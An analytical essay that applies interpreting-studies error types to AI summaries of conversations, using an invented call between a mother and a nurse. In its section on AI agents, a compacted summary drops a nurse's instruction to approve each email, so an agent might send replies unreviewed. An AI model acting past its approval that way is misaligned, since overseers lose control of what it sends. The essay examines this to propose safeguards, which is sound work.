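Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, adapted a framework for rating translations to summaries of news. They kept the words "omission" and "addition" but changed their meanings. An omission became a missing key point, which makes sense for a summary. An addition became unnecessary material that *is* in the source, whereas Barik's additions are things the speaker never said. Huang and colleagues put invented content under "extrinsic inaccuracy", so their count of additions measures something different from an interpreting researcher's. Lux, Sappelli and Larson (2020), in *Truth or Error?*, separated surface errors in how a model transforms the words, which can make a sentence clumsy, from errors in what the result means, which can make it false. A sentence can have either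 kind of error without the other.

Lists of error types for dialogue summaries soon followed. *A Survey on Dialogue Summarization* (2021) describes an early one with eight types, including missing information, references to the wrong person, and errors of negation, tense and modality (words such as "may" and "should"). *CONFIT* (2021) defines these errors by comparing the model's summary with one written by a person. One example swaps the people in "Mohit asked Darlene about the test". The method is convenient, but a model that repeats a mistake in the human summary looks correct.

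Ramnath and colleagues present all five of their dialogue-level types as new, but viewpoint distortion has a forerunner in *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), which lists "stating opinion as fact" as an error type. In its example, a summary states as fact one speaker's opinion that airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves. Viewpoint distortion is wider because it also covers factual claims, such as a mother's statement that she has stopped using a cream.

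Newer models also make new kinds of mistakes, so a list of error types based on older models can miss them. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, had people check summaries by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca. About 38% of the errors were what they call circumstantial inferences, which are plausible conclusions without direct evidence. In one dialogue, two people discuss who will pick up Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls him "their son". Such inferences made up only 1% of the errors of BART, an older summarization model. When the newer models got a reference wrong, they had usually credited a statement to the wrong source, whereas BART had usually confused who a pronoun or noun referred to.

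More lists for particular uses have appeared since. *What's Wrong?* (2024) lists nine error types for meeting summaries. It includes irrelevance because the models kept adding unrelated content. Certainty is more prominent in recent lists. The ten types for financial summaries in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) include "omission of qualifiers", where the summary drops a hedge and makes a tentative claim definite. In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues studied assistants that answer questions about meetings. More than 60% of the failures they found were overconfident paraphrases, unjustified quantities or misattributed speakers. They deliberately searched for questions that would make the assistants fail, so that proportion may not hold for ordinary use.

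### From machine interpreting to summaries

Barik's basic division also appears in AI research. Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, compared 15 error schemes, ten of them for machine translation, and found almost complete agreement that errors of content are omissions, additions or substitutions. They distinguish the three by whether correcting the text requires adding something (an omission), removing something (an addition) or replacing something (a substitution).

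The repair test settles some awkward cases. For example, the hydrocortisone mistake in the Flores study is a substitution, because repairing it means replacing "entire body" with "face". However, Huidrom and Belz had not tried their scheme with real annotators, and they note that omissions must be judged differently in summarization, where the output need not include everything.

Researchers have also used Barik's categories to score machines directly, though for interpreting rather than summarizing. Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, staged a lecture with questions in Warsaw in June 2025. There, two interpreters accredited by the European Union, two students and two commercial machine interpreting systems worked between Polish and English. In samples totalling 2,073 words of the original speech, the accredited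 pair made 11 errors, the students made 27, and the two systems made 53 and 51.

Korybski and colleagues used judgment in applying the categories. At one point the lecturer began a quotation, said "sorry", and started again with "The Pacific is our ocean". The accredited interpreters left out the false start. Strictly, this is an omission, but Korybski and colleagues call it an "effective edition" and consider the result better than the original. One of the machines kept the apology, which made it sound in Polish as if America were apologizing.

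Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, points out that these totals give a trivial slip the same weight as a serious distortion. The ranking is also specific to its time and material. In February 2026, Ding compared five commercial systems with 26 interpreters working from English into Chinese. The strongest system reached the upper human range for meaning on a prepared speech, but no system came close to the better interpreters on an unscripted interview, which is more like what most conversation summaries cover.

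A machine interpreter is still supposed to render everything, so Korybski and colleagues did not have to decide what it could properly leave out. Nobody appears to have published a full matching of interpreter categories to AI summaries. The matching in the table below is a new synthesis, and nobody has tested whether annotators can apply it consistently. The examples are things a summary of the mother's call to the nurse might contain or lack.

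| Interpreter category | Closest type in Ramnath and colleagues | Example in a summary of the call |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Missed conversation | Nothing about the fever |
| Zero rendition | Missed turn | Nothing about the mother's question on school |
| Reduced rendition | Missed conversation | "The rash began three days ago" |
| Addition | Extrinsic conversation | "The nurse recommended hydrocortisone" |
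| Expanded rendition | Extrinsic context, if it explains something | "A fever, which may mean an infection" |
| Editorialization | Extrinsic context | "The mother mistakenly blames the old cream" |
| Substitution | Changed meaning or wrong linking | "Use the new cream three times a day" |
| Summarized rendition | None, as it is not an error | "She has stopped the old cream on his face" |
| Non-rendition | None, unless it explains something | "The call does not say what the new cream is" |
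| False fluency, intrusion | None | None, if the summary is in the language of the call |
| Anomaly | None | A sentence that makes no sense |
| None | Viewpoint distortion | "The old cream caused his sister's asthma" |
| None | Speaker misattribution | "The nurse suspects the old cream caused asthma" |
| None | Speaker identity bias | "She promised to ask the doctor", of a nurse whose gender is unknown |
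| None | Wrong turn sequence | "After the nurse advised a new cream, the mother stopped the old one" |

Addition and substitution are the interpreter error types that best fit AI summaries. Both occur in AI clinical notes in forms that an interpreting researcher would recognize. In *One note in three* (2026), a survey of three AI scribes in use, a patient recalled a blood sugar result of about 7.7% and the note gave a definite 7.0%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes a prompt for reviewing such notes, which gives the example of a patient who reports dizziness and a note that records nausea.

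### Where the categories do not match

False fluency doesn't apply when a model summarizes an English call in English, because there is no foreign word to get wrong or foreign grammar to carry over. Ramnath and colleagues left grammar out of their list because current models write fluent English, though they warn that models aren't fluent in every language. False fluency and intrusion become relevant if a clinic records a consultation in Spanish and wants the note in English.

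Three of the error types without an interpreting counterpart arise because summaries are written in the third person, so a summarizer can get the speaker, the pronoun or the status of a claim wrong. Ramnath and colleagues count "She stopped the old cream" as a viewpoint distortion even if the mother said exactly that, because the transcript can't establish what she did at home. A summary that followed this rule would need "she said" in nearly every sentence. The example summaries in their prompt used many such phrases, which probably made viewpoint distortions less common than they would be with a more ordinary prompt.

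An interpreter has little chance to make a wrong turn sequence error, which places one person's remark ahead of another's, because the interpreter follows the speakers. A summarizer has the whole transcript from the start and often groups remarks by topic. Grouping makes a summary easier to read, but it can also suggest a cause. In the table, the mother seems to have stopped the old cream on the nurse's advice.

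The unit of comparison also changes. Interpreting researchers can compare each rendition with the utterance it renders, and some use smaller units. *MockConf* (2025), a dataset of student interpreting, labels short stretches of speech with categories such as "translation", "paraphrase" or "replacement". About 13% of the words in the original speeches were in stretches with a factual omission. But a summary sentence may draw on remarks several minutes apart, and its closest match can be misleading. "She stopped the old cream" matches one of the mother's remarks but not her correction, so an evaluator has to compare the sentence with the whole call.

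One sentence can also fit several types. "He has a penicillin allergy" leaves out the mother's "I think", so an interpreting researcher could record an omission. Under the financial list in *From Tokens to Semantics*, it would be an omission of qualifiers, which is classed as a hallucination. Ramnath and colleagues describe their types as mutually exclusive, but the sentence could be a missed detail, an exaggeration under changed meaning, or a viewpoint distortion. The choice affects their headline figure, because the summary would count among the 70.3% with a hallucination if annotators chose changed meaning, but not if they chose only viewpoint distortion.

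The labels for interpreter errors can be applied to summaries, even though the errors have different causes. Time pressure and limited memory account for many of an interpreter's omissions, but not for a summarizer's. Ramnath and colleagues found that the summaries they studied missed turns mostly in the middle of a conversation. They suggest that this is because conversations often start with greetings, which they don't count, and because the model gives too much weight to the ending, although the pattern might look like an interpreter falling behind.

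AI summaries also have causes of error that interpreters mostly don't. In *One note in three*, a patient's first name was inaudible in one recording, and the AI scribe made up a name and used it throughout the note. Another scribe documented examination findings from a telephone consultation with no examination. Standard notes have a place for these findings, which may have led the scribe to fill it in. Both errors are still "additions" in interpreter terms, but the remedy is better audio or a template that allows blanks. An interpreter's remedy, such as pausing longer before speaking, would not help.

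Omission is the hardest category to transfer. For an interpreter under a strict code, any missing content is a departure from the original. Ramnath and colleagues offer a lenient and a harsh standard for summaries, and neither identifies the omissions that matter. A summary that says the nurse "gave some advice" passes the lenient standard because it acknowledges the turn, even though it omits the instruction about fever. Under the harsh standard, omitting that instruction is no worse than omitting "maybe four". Ramnath and colleagues leave any standard between the two to future work in particular fields.

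## Omission: what a summary may leave out

A 40-word summary of a 600-word call has to omit most of it, so we learn very little from counting the omissions. Interpreting researchers have more often asked why an interpreter left something out, and especially whether the omission was deliberate. It is hard to ask this of a language model, and even a human interpreter's answer is a poor guide to the harm an omission causes.

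### Barik's four types and Napier's five

Barik divided omissions into four types. As Napier explains them, they are:

- Skipping: the interpreter leaves out a single word.
- Comprehension: the interpreter leaves out a larger unit of meaning because they did not understand it.
- Delay: the interpreter leaves out a larger unit because they have fallen too far behind the speaker.
- Compounding: the interpreter joins elements from different clauses or sentences.

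When Bozok and Kıncal applied these types to interpreting between English and Turkish, delay accounted for 27% of the professionals' omissions and 39% of the students'. Among the professionals, compounding accounted for another 7%, comprehension for less than 1%, and skips for the rest. In the worst case, a student interpreting into English dropped five sentences in a row.

Skipping and compounding describe the rendition, whereas comprehension and delay are judgments about what went wrong in the interpreter's mind. These judgments can be uncertain. When two students did not interpret the opening sentence of a speech, Bozok and Kıncal thought a technical fault might be the cause. They still recorded a failure of comprehension or production, because the speaker was clearly audible on the recordings.

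Omission through delay has no counterpart when a model summarizes a finished transcript. Compounding is a minor type of omission for interpreters, but a summarizer does it in almost every sentence. Like Wadensjö's summarized rendition, compounding may keep or lose what mattered in the remarks it combines.

*Omission in simultaneous interpreting as a deliberate act* (Korpal, 2012) reports that Barik accepted only the loss of articles, connectives, and empty fillers and hedges such as "well" and "you see", and considered every other omission a mistake. That is stricter than Barik's own terminology, in which only substitutions were "errors". Letting a summary drop all hedges would be risky. "I think" is often a filler, but when the mother says it about penicillin, it shows the doctor how sure she is.

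Napier's types depend on what the interpreter knew and intended. Napier and Barker (2004), in *Sign Language Interpreting*, describe the study behind them. Ten interpreters working between English and Auslan interpreted a university lecture on video. The researchers compared the renditions with the lecture, then showed the interpreters the results and asked why they had left things out. In Napier (2005), *Teaching interpreting students to identify omission potential*, an omission is information in the original that does not appear in the rendition and so "potentially alters the meaning". The interviews led to five types:

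- Conscious strategic: the interpreter decides that the rendition will work better without something, perhaps because it is redundant or would mean little to this audience.
- Conscious intentional: the interpreter drops something on purpose because they don't understand it or can't find an equivalent.
- Conscious unintentional: the interpreter hears something, holds it back while waiting for more context, and then loses it.
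- Conscious receptive: the interpreter knows that the speaker said something but could not hear it properly.
- Unconscious: the interpreter doesn't know that anything is missing.

The first two are both deliberate, but one is a skill and the other is a way of getting past a difficulty, so calling an omission deliberate does not distinguish them. Napier also found that the interpreters' omissions depended on their familiarity with the setting and the subject, and argues that every text has an "omission potential" that changes with the situation, so words that are safe to drop in one lecture may be essential in another.

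### How deliberate are deliberate omissions?

Korpal tested whether interpreters cut redundant material on purpose. Eleven trainees and six professionals interpreted two English speeches into Polish, one at 130 words a minute and the other at nearly 180. Korpal had padded both speeches with digressions and repetitions, and chose 19 passages that an interpreter might sensibly cut. These passages included "I know I'm repeating myself now", a comparison with the Jerry Springer show, and the speaker's opinion that "The book is really exciting!"

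The trainees cut an average of 8.1 of these in the slow speech and 10.4 in the fast one. The professionals cut 7 and 9, but there were only six of them, so that difference could easily be chance. Korpal had expected the trainees to stick closer to the slow speech than the professionals did, but found no significant difference between the groups.

Korpal takes the cuts in the slow speech as evidence of choice, since the interpreters had capacity to spare. The questionnaire results are less clear. Participants rated their reasons for omitting things on a scale from 1 (the task had taken all their mental energy) to 7 (they had cut purely to improve the message). The trainees averaged 4.05 and the professionals 4.31, both close to the midpoint. Some said they could not have interpreted the crucial parts of the fast speech if they had kept the redundant ones, which makes those omissions both deliberate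 and forced.

Korpal chose the 19 places because they were safe to cut, so the study also provides little evidence about harm from omissions. Korpal mentions that the trainees' versions of the fast speech lacked some informative content, but the main counts don't include those omissions.

Interpreters tend to see their own omissions favorably. Tayebi (2025), in *An Unavoidable Error or an Intentional Strategy?*, surveyed 42 professionals, and 76% regarded omission as intentional condensation rather than a mistake. However, the questionnaire ended for anyone who denied omitting things or showed no awareness of it, which excluded the people most likely to omit unconsciously. Many of those who remained had trouble judging the effect of their omissions.

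Major and Napier's consultation study suggests that whether a reduction is intentional is largely separate from whether it does harm. Of the 81 reductions, they judged 12 harmful and 20 strategic. They did not class the other 49, well over half, as strategic, but these left the core message intact. If those judgments are right, an evaluator who accepted only strategic omissions would reject dozens of renditions that had done the patient no obvious harm.

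### Judging an omission by its risk

In *On omission in simultaneous interpreting* (2008), Anthony Pym proposed judging omissions by what they put at risk. He reanalyzed an experiment by Daniel Gile, a conference interpreter and researcher, in which interpreters rendered the same speech twice. The second time, they made new errors and omissions, even in passages they had got right before. Gile attributed this to interpreters working close to the limit of their mental capacity, so that a slip can happen almost anywhere.

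Pym noticed that in their second attempt at the speech, interpreters tended to repair omissions that posed a high risk to its aims, while low-risk omissions were about as frequent as before but in different places. Pym concluded that interpreters try hard to avoid omission only where it matters, and described low-risk omissions as "part of a general economy of time management". The conclusion depends on how Pym sorted the omissions, and hearing the speech before may have made its important points easier to catch. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if interpreters treat all content alike.

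A developer could run a similar check on a model much more easily, by generating ten summaries of the same call. It would matter little if only some of them included "maybe four". If three of the ten left out the instruction about fever, the developer would know that the model can include it but doesn't do so reliably. Comparing the summaries would not reveal an omission that occurred in all ten, so somebody would still have to read the transcript.

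*Risk management in translation* (Pym, 2025) defines risk as the estimated probability that a communicative aim will not be achieved. Translators can reduce it by omitting, simplifying or generalizing, and they should spend the most effort on the parts of a text where the stakes are highest. Pym now calls those parts "high-stakes" rather than "high-risk", a correction Gile suggested, because the risk depends on the recipient and the situation.

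Pym adds a complication called the "ruse of trust". An unimportant passage can deserve effort because a mistake anywhere may be used to attack the translator's credibility. The mother's theory about asthma might be such a passage. The doctor may have no use for it, but if the clinic sends the mother a summary without it, she may decide that nobody was listening and trust the rest of the summary less.

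Gile asks how to determine whether a translator has handled an item adequately. Pym answers that a rendition is adequate to the degree that the communication succeeds, since a text has no single correct meaning to measure it against. This standard is only as clear as the aim of the communication. Pym's own aim is for all the participants to benefit, but people don't always share an aim. In one case Pym discusses, a US army unit enters an Afghan village and the interpreter seriously misrepresents what the villagers say. Pym thinks the interpreter wanted the soldiers to trust him and get him out alive. He was managing risk sensibly from his own point of view, but the soldiers and villagers lost information.

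A company that sells an AI scribe may want short notes that doctors like, and a clinic may want notes that fit its billing system. An evaluator therefore has to specify whose risk counts when judging what a summary may omit. For most summaries, the reader's risk should count, because the reader will act on an incomplete account.

### Two questions about the reader

A developer can ask a model why it left out the fever, but the answer will be newly generated text. The model could generate a plausible reason, such as that the mother had already heard the advice, whether or not that reason influenced the summary. Napier's interviews had weaknesses too, but each interpreter could at least remember the lecture and say "I didn't hear that".

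Some parts of Napier's scheme can be applied without an interview. Receptive omissions have a counterpart in speech recognition. If the recording contains "he was never tested" and the transcript doesn't, the summarizing model never had the words, and a better summary prompt won't recover them. An evaluator can detect this by comparing the recording, the transcript and the summary. Strategic omission also applies where people decide what to leave out. If a clinic instructs the model to leave out small talk, the clinic has chosen that omission and can explain it. The same is true if the clinic uses a template with no space for advice about when to call back, though it may not have realized that it was making this choice.

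Other interpreting researchers have already stopped classifying omissions by intention. Cox (2019) compared nine trainees' consecutive and simultaneous interpreting in *Accuracy: Omissions in consecutive versus simultaneous interpreting*, and considered Napier's types hard to apply because a researcher can't easily determine what an interpreter was aware of or intended. Cox instead called an omission non-functional if it lost significant information, and functional if it improved the rendition. One functional omission shortened "single-use and disposable plastics" to "disposable plastics", which means the same thing.

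"Significant" needs a definition, however, and for summaries the reader can supply it. In place of "Was it deliberate?", an evaluator can ask:

1. Would the omitted content change what the reader concludes or does?
2. Can the reader tell that something is missing?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the omission is material. The second question matters because a reader who notices a gap can ask about it. Readers know that summaries leave things out, but that doesn't help them notice a particular missing instruction unless something in the summary points to it. "The nurse also explained when to call back" would be a poor record of what to do, but it would be better than no mention at all, because the mother could call and ask.

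An evaluator could test the first question by writing two summaries that differ only in whether they include the item, giving each to a different group of doctors, and comparing their decisions. This would be slow and expensive, so someone who knows the doctors' work would usually have to predict the result instead. The prediction would still be a judgment, but about a specific reader with a known task, which is easier to argue about than what counts as "core".

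### Five omissions from the call

Suppose a long summary of the mother's call contains everything useful, and an evaluator deletes one item at a time. One copy goes to the doctor, who has to answer the question about school and will keep the summary in the boy's record. Another goes to the mother as a reminder.

| Item left out | Material for the doctor? | Could the doctor tell? | Material for the mother? | Could the mother tell? |
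|---|---|---|---|---|
| The greeting | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The 10-day limit | Possibly | Probably | Yes | Only if she remembers it |
| The penicillin allergy | Yes, if the boy needs an antibiotic | No | Hardly | Yes |
| The unanswered school question | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her correction about the old cream | Yes | No | Hardly | Probably |

A summary can clearly leave out the greeting, because anyone can assume that two people on the phone said hello, and nothing depends on it. But if the nurse confirmed the boy's name and date of birth during the greeting, and the clinic needs a record of that check, the summary should include it.

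If the summary leaves out the 10-day limit, the mother has instructions to use the new cream twice a day but no end date. She heard the limit, but she may forget it and, without a reminder, might use the cream for a month. The doctor would probably notice that the advice had no duration. A smaller omission would be harder to spot. If the summary keeps "for 10 days" but drops "no more than", it looks complete, and the mother may keep using the cream after the rash has gone.

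The allergy shows that the first question has to cover later uses of the summary as well as the immediate one. The allergy doesn't affect whether the boy can go to school, but the summary stays in his record, and a doctor may check it before prescribing if the rash becomes infected next week. If the summary doesn't mention allergies, that could mean that he has none or that nobody asked. A form with a field for allergies would make the gap visible, which a paragraph doesn't do. The omission hardly matters for the mother unless she passes the summary to someone else who looks after her son.

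If the summary omits both the school question and the nurse's promise, the doctor won't know that there is anything to answer, and the mother will keep waiting. She can tell from her copy that the question is missing, and may call again, but the doctor, who could act on it, can't. An omission can therefore be visible to one reader but not another. It would be worse still to keep the question but omit that the nurse didn't answer it, because the doctor might assume that the nurse had dealt with it.

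The mother's correction is different because omitting it changes the meaning of what remains. She first said she had stopped the old cream, then limited that to the boy's face. A doctor who reads only "She has stopped the old cream" may wrongly conclude that it can't be causing the rash on his arms. If the summary left out both remarks, the doctor would know nothing about the old cream and might ask. A summary should therefore never keep a statement that a speaker has withdrawn or limited while dropping the correction. It can safely keep the correction and drop the earlier version, because "She has stopped the old cream on his face" makes sense on its own.

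Several of these dangerous omissions are small. "No more than" and "on his face" are modifiers, so a sentence is still grammatical without them, and a reader is unlikely to notice that they are missing. Cox describes a 1980 study by Andrzej Kopczynski in which interpreters seemed to protect the main information by dropping modifiers first. That is reasonable under pressure, but in medical advice the modifier may state the limit.

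A detail's position in a conversation may also affect whether a summary omits it. In the phone call summaries that Ramnath and colleagues studied, most of the missed turns came from the middle of the call. If that pattern holds here, the mother's correction and the 10-day limit are more likely to be left out than the school question at the end.

Testing one omission at a time has two weaknesses. First, omissions that are harmless individually can mislead together. A doctor would lose little if the summary dropped only "maybe four", or only "I think", but dropping all of the mother's hesitations makes her sound much more certain than she was. Second, it ignores the limit on a summary's length. When the length is fixed, keeping one item pushes out another, so an evaluator who calls an omission material should be able to name something less important that the summary kept. In the 40-word version,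 the sister's asthma takes up six words that could have gone to the fever.

### When the reader is an AI agent

Some summaries are read only by an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as email or a calendar. At each step, the model takes in the conversation so far, including its instructions and the results of its earlier actions. It can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. When a long task has nearly filled the window, the software around the agent can use context compaction, which means asking a model to summarize the earlier conversation and replacing that conversation with the summary so the agent can continue.

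The doctor who reads a poor summary of the mother's call still has medical training, the boy's record and a telephone, but an agent after compaction may have only the summary and a few recent messages. The agent may be able to look up a missing fact, but a missing instruction stops constraining the agent, which has no particular reason to look for it.

Suppose, in another invented example, that the nurse asks an agent to answer 60 emails from parents and adds, "Show me each reply before you send it." The agent drafts replies, the nurse approves them one by one, and after 40 emails the software compacts the conversation. The summary might read:

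> The agent is answering parents' emails for the clinic. It has sent 40 replies, all approved by the nurse. Twenty emails remain.

Each sentence is accurate, but the agent can't learn from the summary that it should show the nurse the other 20. It might even take "approved" to mean that the nurse is happy for the work to continue in the same way. Judged by the two questions about the reader, this omission is about as bad as one can be, because it changes what the agent does next and the agent can't tell that anything is missing.

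A summary can easily omit an instruction of this kind. The instruction takes up one line near the start of a long conversation, while the emails and drafts fill thousands of words, so a summarizer that gives topics space in proportion to their length would leave it out. Nothing goes wrong while the agent follows the instruction, so the conversation contains no incident that would show its importance.

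During a long task, a conversation may be compacted many times, with each summary made from text that includes the previous one. If each compaction has an independent probability *p* of keeping an instruction, the instruction survives *n* compactions with probability *p*ⁿ, which is about 0.60 for *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 10. Real compactions are probably not independent, because an instruction placed prominently in one summary is likely to appear in the next. Even so, once an instruction is missing from the text the agent works with, later summaries can't restore it unless the nurse repeats it or the software gives the agent access to the original conversation.

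The simplest safeguard is to keep instructions word for word, as an interpreter under a strict code would, and summarize everything else. The software can do this fairly easily for instructions given before the task starts, by storing them outside the part of the conversation that it compacts. Instructions that the nurse adds halfway through are harder, because the software has to recognize "not the Wednesday clinic, by the way" as a rule for the rest of the task. For actions that would be hard to undo, a clinic shouldn't rely on the agent's memory at all. If the email program can't send a reply until the nurse clicks a button, losing the instruction does little harm.

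## Addition and substitution: what a summary may infer or reword

A summary that omits the nurse's instruction about fever leaves the mother with nothing to act on, while one that adds or changes an instruction may lead her to act on something nobody told her. But a summarizer can't avoid adding and changing things, because fitting a 600-word call into 40 words requires rewording remarks and joining ones that the speakers kept separate. Interpreters do both too, and Barik divided their additions into four types and their substitutions into five.

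### Four types of addition

A qualifier addition is a new word or phrase that modifies something the speaker said. Bozok and Kıncal found that most of their students' qualifiers were intensifiers, such as "very" before an adjective, though some students also put "about" before exact figures. A summary of the mother's call would add a qualifier if it called the rash "severe".

An elaboration addition explains something or gives more detail. *Speech characteristics as progress indicators in simultaneous interpreting by trainee interpreters* (Vančura, 2017) analyzed 19 trainees who interpreted from English into Croatian over three months. One heard "We tend to get the job not finished" and added "what we started", which is harmless. A summary would elaborate if it told the mother to call back about "a fever, meaning a temperature above 38°C". That is a common definition, but the nurse didn't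 give one.

A relationship addition is a connective, such as "because", that links statements the speaker left separate. A summary might read, "She stopped the old cream because she believes it caused his sister's asthma." The mother said both things but never gave one as the reason for the other. She stopped the cream only on her son's face, which would be a strange precaution against asthma, so she probably had a different reason. The 40-word summary has a milder form of this fault. It leaves out "because" in "She stopped the old cream, which she blames for his sister's asthma", but many readers will still infer that she stopped the cream for that reason.

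A closure addition completes a sentence that the interpreter has rephrased or cut short, and isn't supposed to add anything substantial. But one addition that Vančura classes as closure invents a cause. The speaker said that doctors are not keen to prescribe sleeping pills, and then that most Japanese would refuse a product that might make them less alert at work, because they see constant activity as ideal. The trainee left out this ideal and said, "Therefore, Japanese do not want to take products which might influence their work." The word "therefore" makes the doctors' reluctance the reason Japanese people avoid these products. The trainee also changed "most Japanese" to "Japanese".

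An interpreter's closure only has to finish a sentence, but a summarizer's may supply an outcome for the whole conversation. For example, a summary might end with "The mother was reassured and will follow the nurse's advice" when nothing on the call supports either claim. Ramnath and colleagues found that unsupported comments tended to come at the end of a summary.

Interpreters add much less than they omit. Bozok and Kıncal's four professionals made 133 additions and 519 omissions across both directions. Of the additions, 84 were elaborations and 13 were relationship additions. Bozok and Kıncal consider relationship additions mostly harmless, but in one case a student fell behind, dropped material and then added a connective that made the result misleading or meaningless. Such accidents were rare among the students, but a summarizer has nearly always dropped whatever stood between two remarks,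 so every connective it adds carries this risk.

### Five degrees of substitution

Barik graded substitutions by how much of the sentence they change and how far they alter its meaning. A "semantic error" affects one word or expression, and a "phrasing change" affects more of the sentence. The examples below all come from one instruction on the call: use the new cream twice a day for no more than 10 days.

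| Type | Effect on the meaning | Example in a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Mild semantic error | One expression is slightly wrong | "The new lotion" |
| Gross semantic error | One expression changes the meaning considerably | "For no more than 10 weeks" |
| Mild phrasing change | The wording differs but the gist is intact | "The nurse set a 10-day limit on the new cream" |
| Substantial phrasing change | The meaning differs but some of the gist survives | "The nurse advised a 10-day course of the new cream" |
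| Gross phrasing change | The meaning is considerably different | "The nurse said the new cream would clear the rash in 10 days" |

Interpreters' substitutions also range from mild to gross. A student in Bozok and Kıncal's experiment made a mild semantic error by saying "demolish" for "bomb". Vančura's trainees made gross ones when they turned 45 seconds into 45 minutes and "producers" into "consumers". In a gross phrasing change, the speaker described a grant to the Maoris of "full, exclusive and undisturbed possession of the land", and the trainee said they had received four locations in the territory. The trainee may have misheard "full possession" as "four positions". Speech recognition software can make the same kind of mistake in the transcript that a model is given to summarize.

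The milder degrees of substitution do little to help find errors in summaries. Bozok and Kıncal counted paraphrasing as a mild phrasing change and summarizing as a substantial one, so by their definitions almost every sentence of an AI summary would be a substitution of some degree. Vančura treats mild semantic changes as a normal interpreting tactic. These changes made up 46% of all departures at the start of the training and 34% at the end.

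Deciding which changes are gross is harder, because it depends on what the coder takes the gist to be, much as Major and Napier's results depended on what they took to be the core message. The psychologist David Gerver, who had his own scheme for classifying interpreters' errors, conceded in 1976 that critics could call both his criteria and Barik's "purely subjective" (quoted in Vančura). Coders may also differ about additions. Nursheila (2016), in *An Analysis of Types of Errors and Common Errors*, applied Barik's scheme to 12 students' renditions of two speeches and found only qualifier additions, whereas elaborations were the most common type of addition in Bozok and Kıncal's experiment. The two studies also used different speeches and students, so coding may not explain the difference.

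### One added word

Suppose a summary of the call mentions "a severe rash". If the mother said only "a rash", the summarizer has added a qualifier. If she said "a mild rash", the summarizer has substituted "severe" for "mild". If she said the rash covered both arms and kept the boy awake all night, "severe" may be a fair rewording, though a skin specialist might reserve the word for something worse. An evaluator therefore has to check the call before classifying the word.

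Huidrom and Belz's repair test, based on whether the correction requires removing something or replacing it, is less helpful for summaries than for translations. If a translation changes "a mild rash" to "a severe rash", the repair has to restore "mild". A summary may leave out the severity, so deleting "severe" is an acceptable repair whether the speaker said "a mild rash" or just "a rash". For summaries, it is clearer to call the change an addition if no speaker mentioned the point, and a substitution if a speaker said something else about it. This matches the usual division between extrinsic and intrinsic hallucinations.

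Even so, two careful evaluators could label this error differently. One who compares words would call "severe" an addition, while one who compares claims would call it a substitution, because the summary replaces the claim that the boy has a rash with the narrower claim that he has a severe one. Either convention works if everyone on a project follows it. The harm doesn't depend on the label, because a doctor who reads "severe" may bring the boy in the same day whether the mother said "mild" or gave no description.

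The distinction does affect how an evaluator looks for evidence. The evaluator can confirm a substitution by finding the remark that the summary changed. Confirming an addition means searching the whole conversation and finding nothing that supports it, which takes longer and is easier to get wrong.

### Does it follow from what the speakers said?

An evaluator can test both additions and substitutions by asking whether the summary's statement follows from what the speakers said. The usual standard for textual entailment, "most likely true", is too loose for a medical record. A stricter test is to look for an ordinary situation in which the speakers say exactly what they said but the statement is false. If one comes easily to mind, the statement doesn't follow.

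The evaluator also has to consider what a reader will infer from the sentence beyond its literal meaning. "No more than 10 days" logically implies that the mother should not use the cream for more than two weeks. But a summary that gives the limit as two weeks would mislead her, because readers treat a stated limit as permission to go up to it.

Some inferences are clearly acceptable. The mother said she had stopped the old cream only on her son's face, so a summary can say that she is still using it elsewhere on his body. She never said so, but she wouldn't ordinarily say "only on his face" if she had stopped using the cream altogether. The inference may even be clearer to the doctor than her own words.

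"Her daughter has asthma" is a less certain inference. The boy's sister could be his father's child from another relationship, though most listeners would assume she is the mother's daughter. The difference might matter to a doctor asking about family history, and "his sister" avoids the assumption without making the summary longer.

A true medical fact fails the test if nobody mentioned it. For example, many people with a recorded penicillin allergy turn out not to be allergic when tested. This is relevant because the boy "was never tested", but a reader would assume that the nurse had said it, and the mother might conclude from her copy that penicillin is safe for him. Ferracane and colleagues count even small additions of world knowledge as errors, such as writing "Joe Biden" when the speaker planned to vote for "Biden". That seems too strict, since there is little doubt which Biden the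 speaker meant.

The mother said the old cream had caused the sister's asthma. Silently changing this to "She worries that the old cream could irritate his sister's asthma" makes it sound more reasonable, but it is a substitution. Interpreters may silently correct an obvious slip of the tongue because it differs from what the speaker meant, and a summarizer can do the same if the mother once says "brother" when she clearly means "sister". But a mistaken belief is part of what the speaker meant, so correcting it changes the message.

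"She mentioned that his sister has asthma" is harder to object to, because it follows from what the mother said. But it omits her theory about the cause, which matters if she is likely to distrust the new cream for the same reason. A summary can pass the test for additions and substitutions and still leave out what the doctor most needs to know about her.

### Plausible guesses

"Her daughter" is a circumstantial inference, a type of plausible guess that Ferracane and colleagues found in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca. In another of their dialogues, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The model's summary calls Peyton "their daughter".

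To explain such cases, Ferracane and colleagues cite the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. A parent and daughter both know they are related, so neither mentions it. Grice's observation is true of conversation in general, but applying it here assumes the relationship that the model inferred. The speakers could instead be partners, who also call each other "honey."

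The two models, both from 2023, received a one-line request to summarize dialogues from two public collections, one of chat messages written by linguists and one of spoken conversations. Two professional fact-checkers marked any summary passage that distorted the dialogue or had no support in it, and a linguist on the research team sorted the errors into types.

About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one such passage. An earlier study found errors in fewer than 5% of news summaries by GPT-3, an older model. The difference makes sense because a journalist writes for strangers and explains who everyone is, while friends talking to each other leave most of that out.

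The fact-checkers' instructions show how hard it is to separate inferences from guesses. The fact-checkers were told to mark new information that was "neither common knowledge nor a logical inference", but had to decide for themselves what counted as a logical inference. Their agreement on which passages to mark was about 67%, on a scale where 100% would mean identical markings.

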